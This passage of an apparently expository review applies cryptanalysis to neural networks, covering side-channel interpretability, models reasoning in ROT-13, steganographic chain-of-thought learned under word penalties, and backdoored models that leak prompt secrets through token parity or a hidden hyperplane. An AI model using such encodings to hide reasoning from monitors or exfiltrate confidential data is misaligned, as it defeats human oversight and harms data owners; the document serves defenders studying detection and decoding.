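Other networks attack the chip that runs a cipher. In *side-channel analysis*, an attacker records a physical quantity, such as the chip's power consumption, that depends slightly on the data the chip is processing. Evaluation laboratories use the same methods to certify chips. If a network recovers the key, the laboratory knows that the chip leaks information about the key, but not what the designers should fix.

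*It's Not Just a Phase* (Karayalçin, Krček and Picek, 2025), an earlier version of *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, uses mechanistic interpretability to study what networks compute when trained on three public collections of recordings, CHES_CTF, ESHARD and ASCAD. *Mechanistic Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Attacks* (Sips, 2025) describes the ASCAD recordings as power measurements from an 8-bit ATmega microcontroller running AES-128.

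The chips in these collections use a defense called *masking*. They represent an S-box output s as two "shares", a random mask r and the masked value s ⊕ r, rather than handling s directly. Each share is random on its own, as in a one-time pad, but the recording contains traces of both, and a network can combine them. During training, the networks receive labels based on s but not the masks.

On CHES_CTF, the network made no progress at first, then improved in two sudden jumps. After the first, it could distinguish values of s with many ones from values with few. After the second, it could also distinguish values with an even number of ones from values with an odd number. Both abilities make sense if the network extracts the number of ones in each share, known as its *Hamming weight*. For example, s has an even number of ones exactly when the weights of r and s ⊕ r are both even or both odd.

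Karayalçin and colleagues found this structure in the network's activations. They calculated the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and plotted each recording along two of them. The points formed a grid of alternating even and odd values with about nine steps, matching the nine possible weights of a byte, from 0 to 8. Each direction of the grid seemed to correspond to one share.

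They tested this by activation patching. If one share has weight 0, it is all zeros, so s equals the other share. When they fixed one component near a corner of the grid, the output followed the other share, as expected. They then sorted the recordings by the patched output and assigned weights in the expected proportions, with weight 0 for the first 1/256 of the recordings, weight 1 for the next 8/256, and so on. Repeating this for the other component gave estimated weights for both shares. The estimates also showed that the mask leaked early in the recording, as the chip loaded it, and the masked S-box output leaked later.

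A byte's weight reveals information that masking is meant to hide, though it doesn't determine the byte, since 70 different bytes have weight 4. The method also assumes that the network has already broken one byte of the key. It could still help an attacker, because chips often use the same mask for several bytes, and knowing the mask makes the other bytes easier to attack.

The results for the other two collections were less complete. The ESHARD network made only the first of the two jumps. On ASCAD, the network relied mainly on the two lowest bits of each value. These should form a four-by-four grid, but they formed a three-by-three one because two of the four values looked almost the same in the recordings. Patching changed the ASCAD network's output, but Karayalçin and colleagues say recovering the masks accurately needs more work. Sips applied their techniques to two other networks and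 another set of ASCAD recordings, and found meaningful features but a less clear internal structure.

### The Enigma network

In *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Greydanus (2018) trained a network to use a given key to decrypt messages from the Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Greydanus wanted the network to learn from examples how the machine works, not to break the cipher. The network reads one letter at a time and has 3,000 memory units to store information between letters. Greydanus fixed the order of the rotors and their ring settings and left out the plugboard, so a three-letter key selected one of 17,576 starting positions.

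The network reached over 99 percent accuracy. It had more than 30 million parameters and trained on each key hundreds of times, so it could have memorised the keys' effects. Greydanus therefore kept one key out of training, and the network decrypted 20 test messages encrypted with that key. This is evidence against pure memorisation, but one key is a small test. Accuracy also fell on messages longer than those in training.

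Most memory units were inactive most of the time. Unit 1914's pattern of activity changed completely when the key changed, but a different message under the same key changed only the strength of the activity. Greydanus suggested that the unit switches on when the rotors reach a particular position. In a network trained on the simpler Vigenère cipher, which cycles through the letters of a key, one unit's activity became negative once every n letters for a key of length n, as if it were tracking the position in the key.

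These interpretations are plausible, but Greydanus based them on observation alone. Switching off unit 1914 would directly test whether it detects a rotor position. If it does, the resulting errors should be concentrated around the letters where the machine reaches that position.

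## Language models that reason in code

Greydanus's network learned to decrypt messages that another machine had encrypted, whereas a language model that reasons in code writes the ciphertext itself and then relies on it to reach an answer. In the ROT-13 experiment, Fang and Marks tried to read such reasoning from the model's activations alone.

### A model that reasons in ROT-13

Fang and Marks started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. They collected its responses to user prompts, converted the reasoning to ROT-13 and left the final answers in English, which gave them 85,500 training samples. They fine-tuned the model on these samples with a low-rank method, which adjusts the existing weights only in a limited way. They did not change the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens.

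The test set had 50 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it can answer "Sacramento". It answered 72 percent of the questions correctly. The right person appeared in its encoded reasoning in 73.5 percent of cases and the right state in 83.7 percent, allowing for the model's frequent spelling mistakes.

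Fang and Marks applied the logit lens while the model wrote and measured how often the lens returned the English translation of the word the model was encoding. The rate was highest in the intermediate-to-late layers, peaking around layer 58 of 80.

They then built a pipeline to recover whole transcripts. It takes the lens's most likely token at each position, drops repeated words, and has a small language model rewrite the result as a legible paragraph. A larger model scored each paragraph's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 barely improved the scores, but keeping only the tokens that the lens returned with high confidence improved them significantly.

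Fang and Marks call the pipeline fully unsupervised, which is a slight overstatement. They identified layer 58 as the best by comparing every layer's output with the true English. An analyst without the true English would need another way to choose a layer, perhaps by taking the one whose output looks most like English.

The rewriting step also introduces errors. One question asked about the US secretary of state in 2009, and the model's reasoning named only Hillary Clinton. The rewritten paragraph also named Condoleezza Rice, as secretary under George W. Bush. The lens had returned the token "Cond" several times with high confidence. Rice held the office until January 2009, so the model may have represented her internally without writing her name. If so, the lens detected something that a perfect decryption of the text would have missed, and the rewriting model turned it into a false statement.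 In the Sally Ride example, the rewriting model added a birth year, 1951, that appears in neither the reasoning nor the lens output. The year is correct, but it came from the rewriting model's training.

### Breaking the same text with letters alone

A codebreaker could read this model's reasoning without examining its internals. The most common letter in long ROT-13 text is usually R, which stands for E. The one-letter word V must stand for "I" or "A", so the shift is 13 or 21, and decoding one more word shows which. The analyst could also guess how the text begins. The transcripts that Fang and Marks print all begin "Okay, so I need to figure out", and ROT-13 turns "Okay" into "Bxnl". Any of these methods recovers the exact text, including spelling mistakes, whereas the pipeline returns only an approximation.

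A cipher that replaced each letter with an arbitrary other letter would be only a little harder to break. It has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. By the unicity formula, 88/0.8 = 110 bits of English, or about 24 letters, are enough in principle to single out the key. Frequency analysis needs more text than that, and *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn languages from enciphered text, notes that it needs a considerable amount to break such ciphers. But a single transcript from the ROT-13 model has roughly a thousand letters.

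Reading ROT-13 doesn't require a model's activations. The experiment is interesting mainly because the pipeline never uses the fact that A becomes N, or anything else about the letters, so in principle it would work just as well on a cipher that no codebreaker could solve. The pipeline only needs the model to represent each word in English before encoding it, and this model evidently did.

A second test by Fang and Marks supports this. They recorded the activations that the name of a person or state, such as "Sally Ride", produced in plain English, subtracted those for random words, and compared the result with the activations during encoded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the encoded text mentioned the same person or state, most clearly around layer 20. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) found similar evidence in prompts where some words stood for others. Six models did slightly but consistently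 better when the substitution was reversible than when it was not, and showed signs of decoding the words internally.

It is much less certain that other codes would leave English inside the model. Fang and Marks point out that their training method, low-rank fine-tuning on translations of the model's own earlier reasoning, may have favoured a solution that keeps most of the original activations intact. The easiest way to learn the task was probably to keep reasoning in English and add a translation step at the end. They warn that a code that arose through reinforcement learning might have no such step.

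The logit lens also returns only single tokens, which limits what researchers can learn from it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that writes sentences. One model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. If the two models shared a code in which the first always wrote "cat" for "dog" and the second always reversed the swap, the reconstruction would be perfect but the description would mislead every human reader.

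Denamganaï also tested whether a language model could use these readings to pick the true account of a conversation from close but false ones. Shuffled evidence would score 0 and a perfect ranking 100 percent. The model scored 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself. With descriptions of activations, it scored 12 percent for one model and about 25 percent for another, and with the logit lens it scored at most 7 percent. Denamganaï took each reading from a single activation, while Fang and Marks combined readings from a whole transcript, so the two results don't conflict. Together they suggest that an analyst should trust the lens more on the topic of some reasoning than on its details.

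Some experimental models write no intermediate text and carry their reasoning forward as activations. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that simple heuristics could recover the expected steps from those activations when the model's answer was correct, but less readily when it was wrong. This makes the heuristics less useful to auditors, who usually care most about the wrong answers.

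### Substitutes for penalised words

Fang and Marks chose their model's cipher, but in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) let training determine the encoding. They rewarded models for correct answers and penalised them for using certain words in their reasoning.

In one task, a model with 3 billion parameters did multiplication. When the asterisk was penalised, the model wrote "times" instead. When "times" and a few other terms were also penalised, it switched to "\cdot", the typesetting command for a multiplication dot. With about 70 forbidden terms, it used a different Unicode character that looks like an asterisk. A simple word filter misses these substitutes, but a person can read them at once.

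The coin task produced a less obvious code. The model has to work out which side a coin ends on, given its starting side and whether each flip landed on the same side as before. Skaf and colleagues penalised "heads", "tails" and their abbreviations. In the successful run they describe, the model wrote R for heads and L for tails.

This is a *codebook*, a list of words with a fixed substitute for each. Letter counts are no help against this one, because heads and tails are equally common and swapping them gives equally plausible reasoning. But the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the true side after each flip, so an analyst who has the prompts has known plaintext. Suppose the coin starts on heads:

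| Information in the prompt | True side | Model writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip 1: different side | Tails | L |
| Flip 2: same side | Tails | L |
| Flip 3: different side | Heads | R |

After one flip, L could mean "tails" or "different". The second flip rules out "different", because the coin stayed on the same side and the model wrote L again. This check is useful because the models in other runs used S and D for heads and tails, which an analyst could easily have misread as "same" and "different".

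Breaking a codebook takes more known plaintext than breaking a cipher like ROT-13, where one known letter is enough to work out the whole key. Learning that L means tails doesn't help an analyst identify the substitute for any other word, so the analyst has to see each entry in use. Common entries can be worked out quickly, but rare ones may never appear. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models trained on larger codebooks, which replace numerals and the main vocabulary of a task. The same method should break those codebooks wherever an analyst can calculate the intermediate results from the question.

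The third task produced a less regular encoding. Skaf and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about characters in stories and penalised it for using their names. The model replaced the names with nicknames, initials, generic nouns, Chinese text, strings of nonsense syllables or the name "Raz", and it also replaced names that had never been penalised. So it had learned a habit of replacing names rather than a list of substitutes, and a dictionary compiled from one set of stories would not cover the next. An analyst would have to match each substitute to a character by what the character does, and even that may not be enough if "Raz" stands for several people in the same story.

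Models don't easily learn such codes in training. Only one of three runs on the coin task succeeded, though models learned faster when the prompt suggested substitutes. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to train a small model to solve mathematics problems with reasoning that did not look like mathematics. With a strengthened monitor, about 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning produced no reasoning that was both illegible and helpful. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* likewise found little sign that models restricted in their wording put useful reasoning into the permitted tokens. The paper tentatively attributes this to translating the reasoning and solving the problem competing for computation.

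### How quickly models learn to hide a calculation

Schulz and colleagues studied mainly how models use a code, which is a separate problem from discovering one. They compared *steganographic reasoning*, in which a model hides a calculation inside an answer that seems to be about something else, with two simpler skills. In *steganographic messaging*, the model only hides values it is given, as a model fine-tuned to carry a payload does. In *encoded reasoning*, the text is unreadable but is not disguised as something else. The R and L of the coin task are encoded reasoning, although Skaf and colleagues call them steganographic because their word filter could not detect them.

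Two of the hidden calculations were a running sum modulo 3, which has three possible values, and tracking the ball in a shell game with five cups. The model recorded each intermediate value in the formatting or spacing of its answer, using a scheme the researchers supplied.

Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models on correct examples and counted the training steps until 95 percent of the encoded values were right. Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. The table gives the steps for the other two behaviours, with the final accuracy in brackets where training ended without success:

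| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: steganographic reasoning | Cups: messaging | Cups: steganographic reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | over 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | over 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | over 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | over 19,000 (50%) |
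| Inkling | 1,000 | over 2,000 (36%) | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time on the sum and 20 percent on the cups, so some of these runs had learned almost nothing. Models that did learn steganographic reasoning needed between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps for it as for messaging. The largest model, Inkling, followed the same pattern, though it trained for only twice as long as it had needed for messaging.

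Reinforcement learning gave the same order on an easier task, tracking a two-valued state. The Qwen model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred steps. Its accuracy on steganographic reasoning was still 69 percent after 760 steps, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It got the first value right but was close to guessing from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model was messaging, since it worked out the first few values silently and then merely wrote them down.

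The packing puzzle was the exception. The model tries several ways of packing a set of items, and its choice of which ones to try can carry information without affecting the answer. The same Qwen model took about twenty steps to learn to hide its calculation in these choices. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to do so from instructions and examples alone. It encoded all 24 values correctly and answered the hidden question correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer immediately.

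When training rewarded only the final hidden answer, a larger Qwen model also began to encode the intermediate values correctly as its answers improved. The prompt had supplied the encoding scheme, so the model did not have to invent one, but the result still makes the findings from the other tasks less reassuring. Schulz and colleagues point out that the transcripts of AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names, and recommend that monitors pay particular attention to them.

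### Changing one encoded value

A model may encode values accurately in its text but never use what it wrote. It could instead compute each value internally from the prompt. An analyst who decoded the text would then learn the values but not how the model reached its answer.

The corruption test checks for this. The analyst changes one encoded value, lets the model continue from there and sees whether the error spreads. Here is an example with a running sum modulo 3 and the inputs 4, 2, 7 and 5, where the analyst changes the second value from 0 to 1:

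| Input | True sum | If the model reads its code | If the model recalculates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 (changed) | 1 (changed) |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is differential analysis of how a model reads its own output. The input difference is a change to one encoded value, and the output difference is whatever changes after it. The method resembles activation patching, but the analyst edits text instead of activations. It requires no access to the weights, only a way to make the model continue from an edited answer.

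Skaf and colleagues used a simple version on the coin task. They started the model's reasoning with "Flip 1: R" on all 320 prompts, whatever the coin had done, and accuracy fell from 98 to 56 percent. It fell to 55 percent with L but stayed at 98 with "Flip 1:" and no letter, so the model was using the letters R and L in its calculation. The inserted letter should be right about half the time, so accuracy would have fallen to about 49 percent if every wrong letter had made the final answer wrong. The model therefore seems to have recovered from a wrong letter about one time in eight.

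Schulz and colleagues tested eight runs that had learned steganographic reasoning, changing each of the nine encoded values in turn and generating 20 continuations each time. The clearest result came from the Qwen model trained on the running sum. Changing the first, second, third or fourth value spread the error to 2.5, 8, 19 or 45 percent of the later values, respectively. Changing a value after the fourth spread it to between 80 and 95 percent. This model could evidently recalculate a sum of two or three numbers, but relied on its own code for longer ones. The failed runs had also encoded only the first few values correctly, so the limit of silent calculation was about the same in two separate measurements.

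The other seven runs are harder to interpret. Schulz and colleagues report how many of the later values followed the error and, for most runs, how many returned to the truth. Some would do either by luck, so the last column gives the share that would match by guessing:

| Run | Followed the error | Returned to the truth | Either one by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packing puzzle, first run | 84% | not given | 50% |
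| Packing puzzle, second run | 71% | not given | 50% |
| Sum, Inkling-Small | 53% | 24% | 33% |
| Sum, Nemotron-3-Super | 28% | 43% | 33% |
| Cups, Inkling-Small | 52% | 20% | 20% |
| Cups, gpt-oss-120B | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Cups, Nemotron-3-Super | 32% | 31% | 20% |

Inkling-Small read its code on both tasks, and so did the packing-puzzle models, though 71 percent is weaker evidence when the state has only two values. gpt-oss-120B followed the error about twice as often as chance and returned to the truth no more often than chance. Schulz and colleagues describe Nemotron-3-Super as mostly recalculating on the running sum, but its results are close enough to chance that the change may just have confused it.

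Schulz and colleagues acknowledge a more general problem, which is that an altered text is unlike anything the model would have written. The test shows which source the model follows when the code and its own silent calculation disagree, but in normal use the two agree, and the model might draw on both. The researchers call the evidence good but not conclusive.

An analyst has to know at least part of a code to write a wrong value in it. An analyst who does not yet know any of the code could still replace a stretch of encoded text with one from a different transcript and see whether the model's answer changes. If the answer never changes, that stretch is probably not worth decoding.

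Another part of the same study shows that accuracy alone can mislead. Zolkowski and colleagues had reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a tracking task when instructed to hide its working in the first letters of its sentences. Schulz and colleagues noticed that those instructions also explained the task more fully than the ordinary prompt. They repeated the experiment on seven similar models with a fairer comparison, and two still gained 4 to 5 points. But when they decoded the first letters, the supposed working was no more accurate than guessing. One of the two models wrote about 4.5 sentences with a relevant first letter whether it had 3 states to record or 12. The gains therefore did not come from a hidden calculation in the letters.

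### Translating a code without known pairs

The researchers knew the plaintext for all of these codes, because they had chosen the cipher or could calculate the true values. When networks invent a code between themselves, an analyst may have only the messages and a rough idea of their subject. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate such messages into English.

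Levy and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a guessing game. The sender is given a photograph and sends a message of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The receiver is given the message and ten photographs, and has to pick the one the sender was given. The researchers recorded the messages and separately collected English captions of photographs from the same collection, but did not give the translator any pairings of captions with messages.

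The translator starts as a language model trained on English, then trains on the messages as well. After that, it learns mainly through *back-translation*. It translates a message into English, then learns to recover the original message from that translation, and it does the same with captions in the other direction. The translations are poor at first, but each direction produces training data for the other. The method depends on the messages and captions having a similar structure. For example, if photographs of people on surfboards are common, both the captions and the messages should reflect that.

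Levy and colleagues compared the translations with human captions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping word sequences. They varied the nine wrong photographs in the game:

| Wrong photographs | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same category (other giraffes) | 70.5% | 7.4 |
| Related category (a cow) | 77.4% | 6.1 |
| Random | 80.2% | 6.9 |
| Nine different categories | 78.4% | 9.2 |
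| Any, with untrained networks | 13.6% | 0.07 |

These scores are low by the standards of ordinary translation, but the same system scored only 5.7 on Chinese captions, for which it had fewer examples, and almost zero on messages from untrained networks. A second measure, which compares a text directly with the photograph, gave 0.15 for translations of the untrained networks' messages, 0.19 for the best translations and 0.29 for human captions. The best translations were therefore a little under a third of the way from the untrained networks' score to that of human captions.

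The translations usually got the main subject right, but the other details were sometimes invented. One ended with "and a mouse", though the photograph had no mouse. Levy and colleagues think the system pads its output to the usual length of a caption.

The messages may also have contained little detail to translate. If a message means only "person surfing", no method could recover the colour of the surfboard from it. Six symbols could carry 36 bits, but in the game with nine different categories the messages had an entropy of about 7.7. If that figure is in bits, the networks used the equivalent of about 200 equally common messages for the whole collection of photographs. Most of the messages in the test had already appeared in training. Such a code is closer to a short codebook than to a language, and an analyst with a few thousand known pairs could list its entries.

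A translator for one pair of networks is unlikely to work for another. Levy and colleagues trained several pairs on the same game with different random starting points. The photographs whose messages translated well differed from pair to pair, so the researchers conclude that each pair had developed its own code.

One could in principle apply the method to a language model's encoded reasoning, using ordinary reasoning about similar questions as the English collection. Like letter counts, it would fail on the coin task because heads and tails play identical roles, so the statistics can't distinguish a correct translation from one that swaps them.

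Levy and colleagues propose checking future translations by turning them back into messages and testing whether the receiver still responds correctly. Denamganaï's argument about relabelled words applies here too. A translator that consistently swapped "giraffe" and "zebra" could pass this check, because translating back would undo the mistake. To expose it, an analyst who can run the sender only has to give the sender a photograph of a giraffe and translate the resulting message.

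## Secrets hidden in the word choices of fine-tuned models

A language model can also hide secret information in ordinary English, unlike encoded reasoning and the messages that Levy and colleagues translated, which are visibly in code. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without the user's knowledge. An attacker fine-tunes an open model to hide secrets in its answers, taking them from its prompts, and offers the model for download. A company runs it on its own machines, believing that its confidential documents are safe there, and publishes some of the answers. The attacker can then read the secrets in the published text.

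### One bit per token

At most points in a text, several tokens would do equally well. Meier and colleagues' scheme divides the vocabulary into two groups, so that each token the model writes carries one bit. A token with an even identification number means 0, and one with an odd number means 1. In their example the secret is "os". The letter o is 01101111 in ASCII, the standard 8-bit code for text, and the model's answer begins like this:

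| Token | Number | Bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 32 | 0 |
| harbor | 57511 | 1 |
| with | 449 | 1 |
| a | 264 | 0 |
| sail | 30503 | 1 |
| boat | 38865 | 1 |
| , | 11 | 1 |
| nice | 6555 | 1 |

The constraint can cause grammatical errors. Three tokens later, the model writes "an harbor" instead of "a harbor" because the next bit is 1 and the number for "a" is even.

People can notice the altered answers if they are looking for them. Annotators who compared an altered answer with a normal one picked the altered one 86 or 91 percent of the time, depending on the model. When they judged answers one at a time, and half were altered, they were right about 80 percent of the time. Odd spelling and capitalization were common clues. Meier and colleagues say that their models can evade human detection, but this seems to be true only when users aren't suspicious.

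Fully fine-tuned models encoded between 92 and 99 percent of the bits correctly. On familiar prompts, the best model encoded all 32 bits of a four-letter secret correctly 87 percent of the time, and a majority vote over three answers raised this to more than 97 percent.

### Payload recoverability

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, asked how easily a defender could decode such a channel. Their defender can inspect and query the model but does not have the key. They define *payload recoverability* with two scores:

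- R_bucket is the best accuracy that any classifier in a chosen family achieves when it predicts the hidden bits from the tokens. Guessing scores 50 percent.
- R_secret is the best accuracy that a further classifier achieves when it predicts the secret from those predicted bits.

The classifiers don't receive the key, but they train on outputs whose hidden bits are known. Both scores therefore measure how well a known-plaintext attack works.

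The odd/even scheme scores 100 percent on both. Its grouping rule has no key, so anyone who thinks to check whether the numbers are odd or even can read every bit. One message is enough to confirm the guess, since an unrelated rule would match 32 bits only about once in four billion tries. ASCII is also fixed, so a small network learns to turn the bits into letters without error.

Westphal and colleagues then replaced the odd/even rule with one that has a key. A language model represents each token as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places the token in a space with thousands of dimensions. A secret direction determines a *hyperplane*, a flat boundary that divides this space in two, as a line divides a page. Each token's score is the sum of its embedding's numbers, weighted by those of the secret direction, and tokens that score above the median carry a 1. In one of their examples,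 "cat" and "dog" score 0.3 and 0.5, while "run" and "jump" score −0.2 and −0.4. The median is 0.05, so the animals carry a 1 and the verbs carry a 0.

With this rule, recoverability fell on both measures. Westphal and colleagues call the reduction substantial, but they show it only as points on a chart, without percentages. They also tried a letter code based on embeddings instead of ASCII. On its own, it did not change R_secret, because it is still a fixed code that a classifier can learn.

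The hyperplane rule was also easier for most of the models to learn. In one 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the share of secrets hidden with no wrong bits rose from 17 to 30 percent.

### How many messages would reveal the hyperplane

A low score shows only that the classifiers tested failed, much as Abadi and Andersen's original Eve failed against ciphers that newly trained Eves could partly read. A cryptanalyst would start from the fact that a hyperplane is a linear rule. The defender has the embeddings and lacks only the secret direction, which is 4,096 numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

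The defender can also get known plaintext. Westphal and colleagues' prompts mark the secret with the word "secret", and Meier and colleagues' prompts use "Key". A defender who knows the marker can invent secrets, submit them and record the answers. Each answer gives 32 tokens, each labelled with the bit it should carry. A defender who doesn't know the marker has to guess it, but an attacker who wants real secrets needs a marker that occurs in real documents, such as "password".

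A pair shows which side of the hyperplane the token is on, but not the token's exact score. If it gave the score, 4,096 independent pairs would determine the direction, and 128 messages would supply them. The pairs also contain errors, because the model sometimes chooses a token from the wrong group. In Westphal and colleagues' tests of decoding reliability, nearly all the models got between 94 and 99 percent of the bits right.

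The following figures are a rough estimate, not a result from their study, and nobody appears to have tested them on a real model. They assume that 5 percent of the labels are wrong, that every token in the sample is different, and that the embeddings point in random directions. The defender chooses the direction that gives the smallest total squared error. If n is the number of pairs and d the number of dimensions, the angle θ between the estimated and true directions satisfies

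tan²θ ≈ 0.94 / (n/d − 1)

and the estimate puts a new token in the wrong group with probability θ/180°.

| Labelled pairs | Pairs per dimension | Messages | New tokens in the correct group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 2 | 256 | 76% |
| 20,480 | 5 | 640 | 86% |
| 40,960 | 10 | 1,280 | 90% |
| 81,920 | 20 | 2,560 | 93% |

Encoding errors make little difference. With no errors, ten pairs per dimension would give 92 percent instead of 90.

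Repeated words matter more, because ordinary text uses "the" and "of" constantly, and the tenth "the" gives the defender no new information about the direction. A defender should perhaps plan for 10,000 messages rather than 1,280. That is 320,000 tokens, which a company could generate on its own hardware within hours. Repetition also helps the defender, who can look up the group of any token that has already appeared often enough. This would cover most words in a new message, and the defender would need the estimated direction only for the rest.

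Just detecting a hyperplane rule takes far less data. By a similar calculation, averaging the embeddings from about 840 pairs, or 26 messages, should give a direction that sorts new tokens correctly 60 percent of the time. On 1,000 new tokens, that accuracy would be more than five standard deviations above chance. The test tokens must be words that did not appear in the first sample, and the secrets should be random so that neither bit is tied to particular positions in the answer.

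Westphal and colleagues had samples of about this size. They generated 1,000 messages per model for a separate experiment with probes and trained on 800 of them, which contain 25,600 pairs. By the formula, that many pairs would be enough to sort about 87 percent of new tokens correctly if none repeated. They used three sets of 2,000 messages, or 192,000 pairs, to measure how reliably each model hid its secrets.

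The paper does not report how many messages were used to train the recoverability classifiers, but their design would have limited them regardless. Two of the four saw only token numbers, which contain no useful information about a hyperplane. The other two saw embeddings reduced from thousands of dimensions to 50. If the embeddings varied equally in all 4,096 directions, the best possible classifier using 50 of them would be right less than 54 percent of the time, however much data it had. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than others, so the true limit is higher. The classifiers also received all 32 tokens at once and had to learn which token carried which bit, whereas a codebreaker would assume that the same rule applies at every position. The low scores are therefore probably due more to the classifiers' limitations than to the strength of the scheme.

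### Trying seeds and comparing probabilities

A defender may be able to recover the secret direction from a few messages instead of thousands. The direction comes from a random number generator, which always produces the same direction from the same starting number, or seed. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, we should assume the defender knows the generator. A 32-bit seed has about four billion possible values, and two or three messages contain enough information to identify the right one despite the errors. A modern graphics processor could test every value in less than a day. The published experiments used 42 as the seed, so a search counting up from zero would have found it almost immediately.

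A defender who has the weights can also use a differential test to learn about many tokens at once. The defender asks the same question twice, first with the secret "aaaa" and then with "caaa". In ASCII, a is 01100001 and c is 01100011, so only the seventh bit changes. The defender fixes the first six tokens of the answer and compares the probabilities that the model gives to every possible seventh token. Tokens that mean 1 should become more likely with "caaa", and tokens that mean 0 less likely.

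Westphal and colleagues did not try this, but one of their results suggests it would work. When they made the models choose tokens more randomly, the share of correct bits hardly changed. They explain that training had moved probability towards the whole correct group rather than towards a single token. Very unlikely tokens would still give unreliable labels, so the defender would need to repeat the test with different questions.

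If the letter code is also secret, the defender can submit one secret with many different questions. All the tokens at a given position then belong to the same group, apart from errors. The defender doesn't yet know whether that group means 0 or 1, but can still use these matches to look for the hyperplane.

### Tests on the text alone

Defenders often have to work without known secrets. Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, usually checks whether a text's statistics differ from normal. One such statistic is *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model and is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty. Westphal and colleagues calculated the lowest possible perplexity of a hidden channel in a model that always chooses its most probable token. With n groups it is 2^((n−1)/n), or 1.41 for two groups, and it never exceeds 2 however many bits each token carries.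 They argue that a shift of this size would not stand out, because all fine-tuning changes a model's statistics.

A drop in general ability is also not a dependable warning that a model is hiding secrets. Models that Westphal and colleagues trained only to hide secrets scored 9 to 33 percentage points lower on average across four standard benchmarks, but with a different training mixture, the smallest loss was under 3 points.

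But a codebreaker would test for something more specific than perplexity. The ASCII codes for lowercase letters all begin with 011, so 12 of the 32 bits in a four-letter secret are always the same. Ordinary text decoded with the odd/even rule would match all 12 only about once in 4,096 tries. A defender who suspects that rule could detect the channel from a few answers without knowing any secrets.

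This weakness remains when a hyperplane divides the vocabulary into groups. The ninth token always carries a 0 and the tenth always carries a 1, so the two positions draw on opposite halves of the vocabulary. A common word such as "the" should turn up in both positions in ordinary text, but in text with a payload it would be common in one and rare in the other. There is no obvious reason for harmless fine-tuning to produce this pattern, so comparing word counts by position should expose the channel given enough answers. Westphal and colleagues do not report such a test, and describe detection from outputs alone as an open problem. The test would fail against their embedding-based letter code, because every bit in that code is 1 for half the alphabet.

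An analyst who has only the published text must also split it into tokens again, and may not recover the original tokens. When Westphal and colleagues retokenized Wikipedia passages with Llama's tokenizer, 7.3 percent of tokens changed group under the odd/even rule but only 0.45 percent did under the hyperplane rule, because the new token usually had a similar embedding and stayed on the same side of the hyperplane.

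### Reading the secret from activations

Westphal and colleagues' own detection method uses linear probes. They put 1,000 random secrets into simple prompts unlike those used in fine-tuning, recorded activations at four layers while the model answered, and trained probes on the activations from 800 of the answers. They then compared the probes' results on the other 200 with results for the base model, before fine-tuning.

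Probes that predicted individual bits were generally about as accurate on the fine-tuned models as on the base models through the intermediate layers. At the final layer, accuracy on the fine-tuned models rose to between 95 and 100 percent for every scheme except the one that used embeddings for both the letter code and the groups, while accuracy on the base models stayed near 60 percent. Westphal and colleagues summarise the late-layer results as up to 33 percent higher accuracy in fine-tuned models than in base models.

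The jump at the final layer is unsurprising, because the activations there determine the next token, and the token's group encodes the bit. Training a bit probe also requires the defender to know the correct bits for each secret, and a defender who knows the whole scheme could decode the text without a probe.

Another probe is more useful to a defender who doesn't know the scheme. It predicts the embeddings of the secret's four letters from the activations at all 32 positions. Its score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The base model also scores above 0, because the secret is in the prompt and any model may keep some trace of it, so only a score well above the base model's is suspicious.

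Westphal and colleagues tested this probe on a control that was meant to make the text impossible to decode. They combined the 32 bits by exclusive-or with a mask calculated from the secret itself, so that removing the mask would require knowing the secret already. These are the final-layer scores:

| Model | Letter code before masking | Base model | Low-rank fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
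| Llama, 8 billion parameters | ASCII | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | From embeddings | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | ASCII | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
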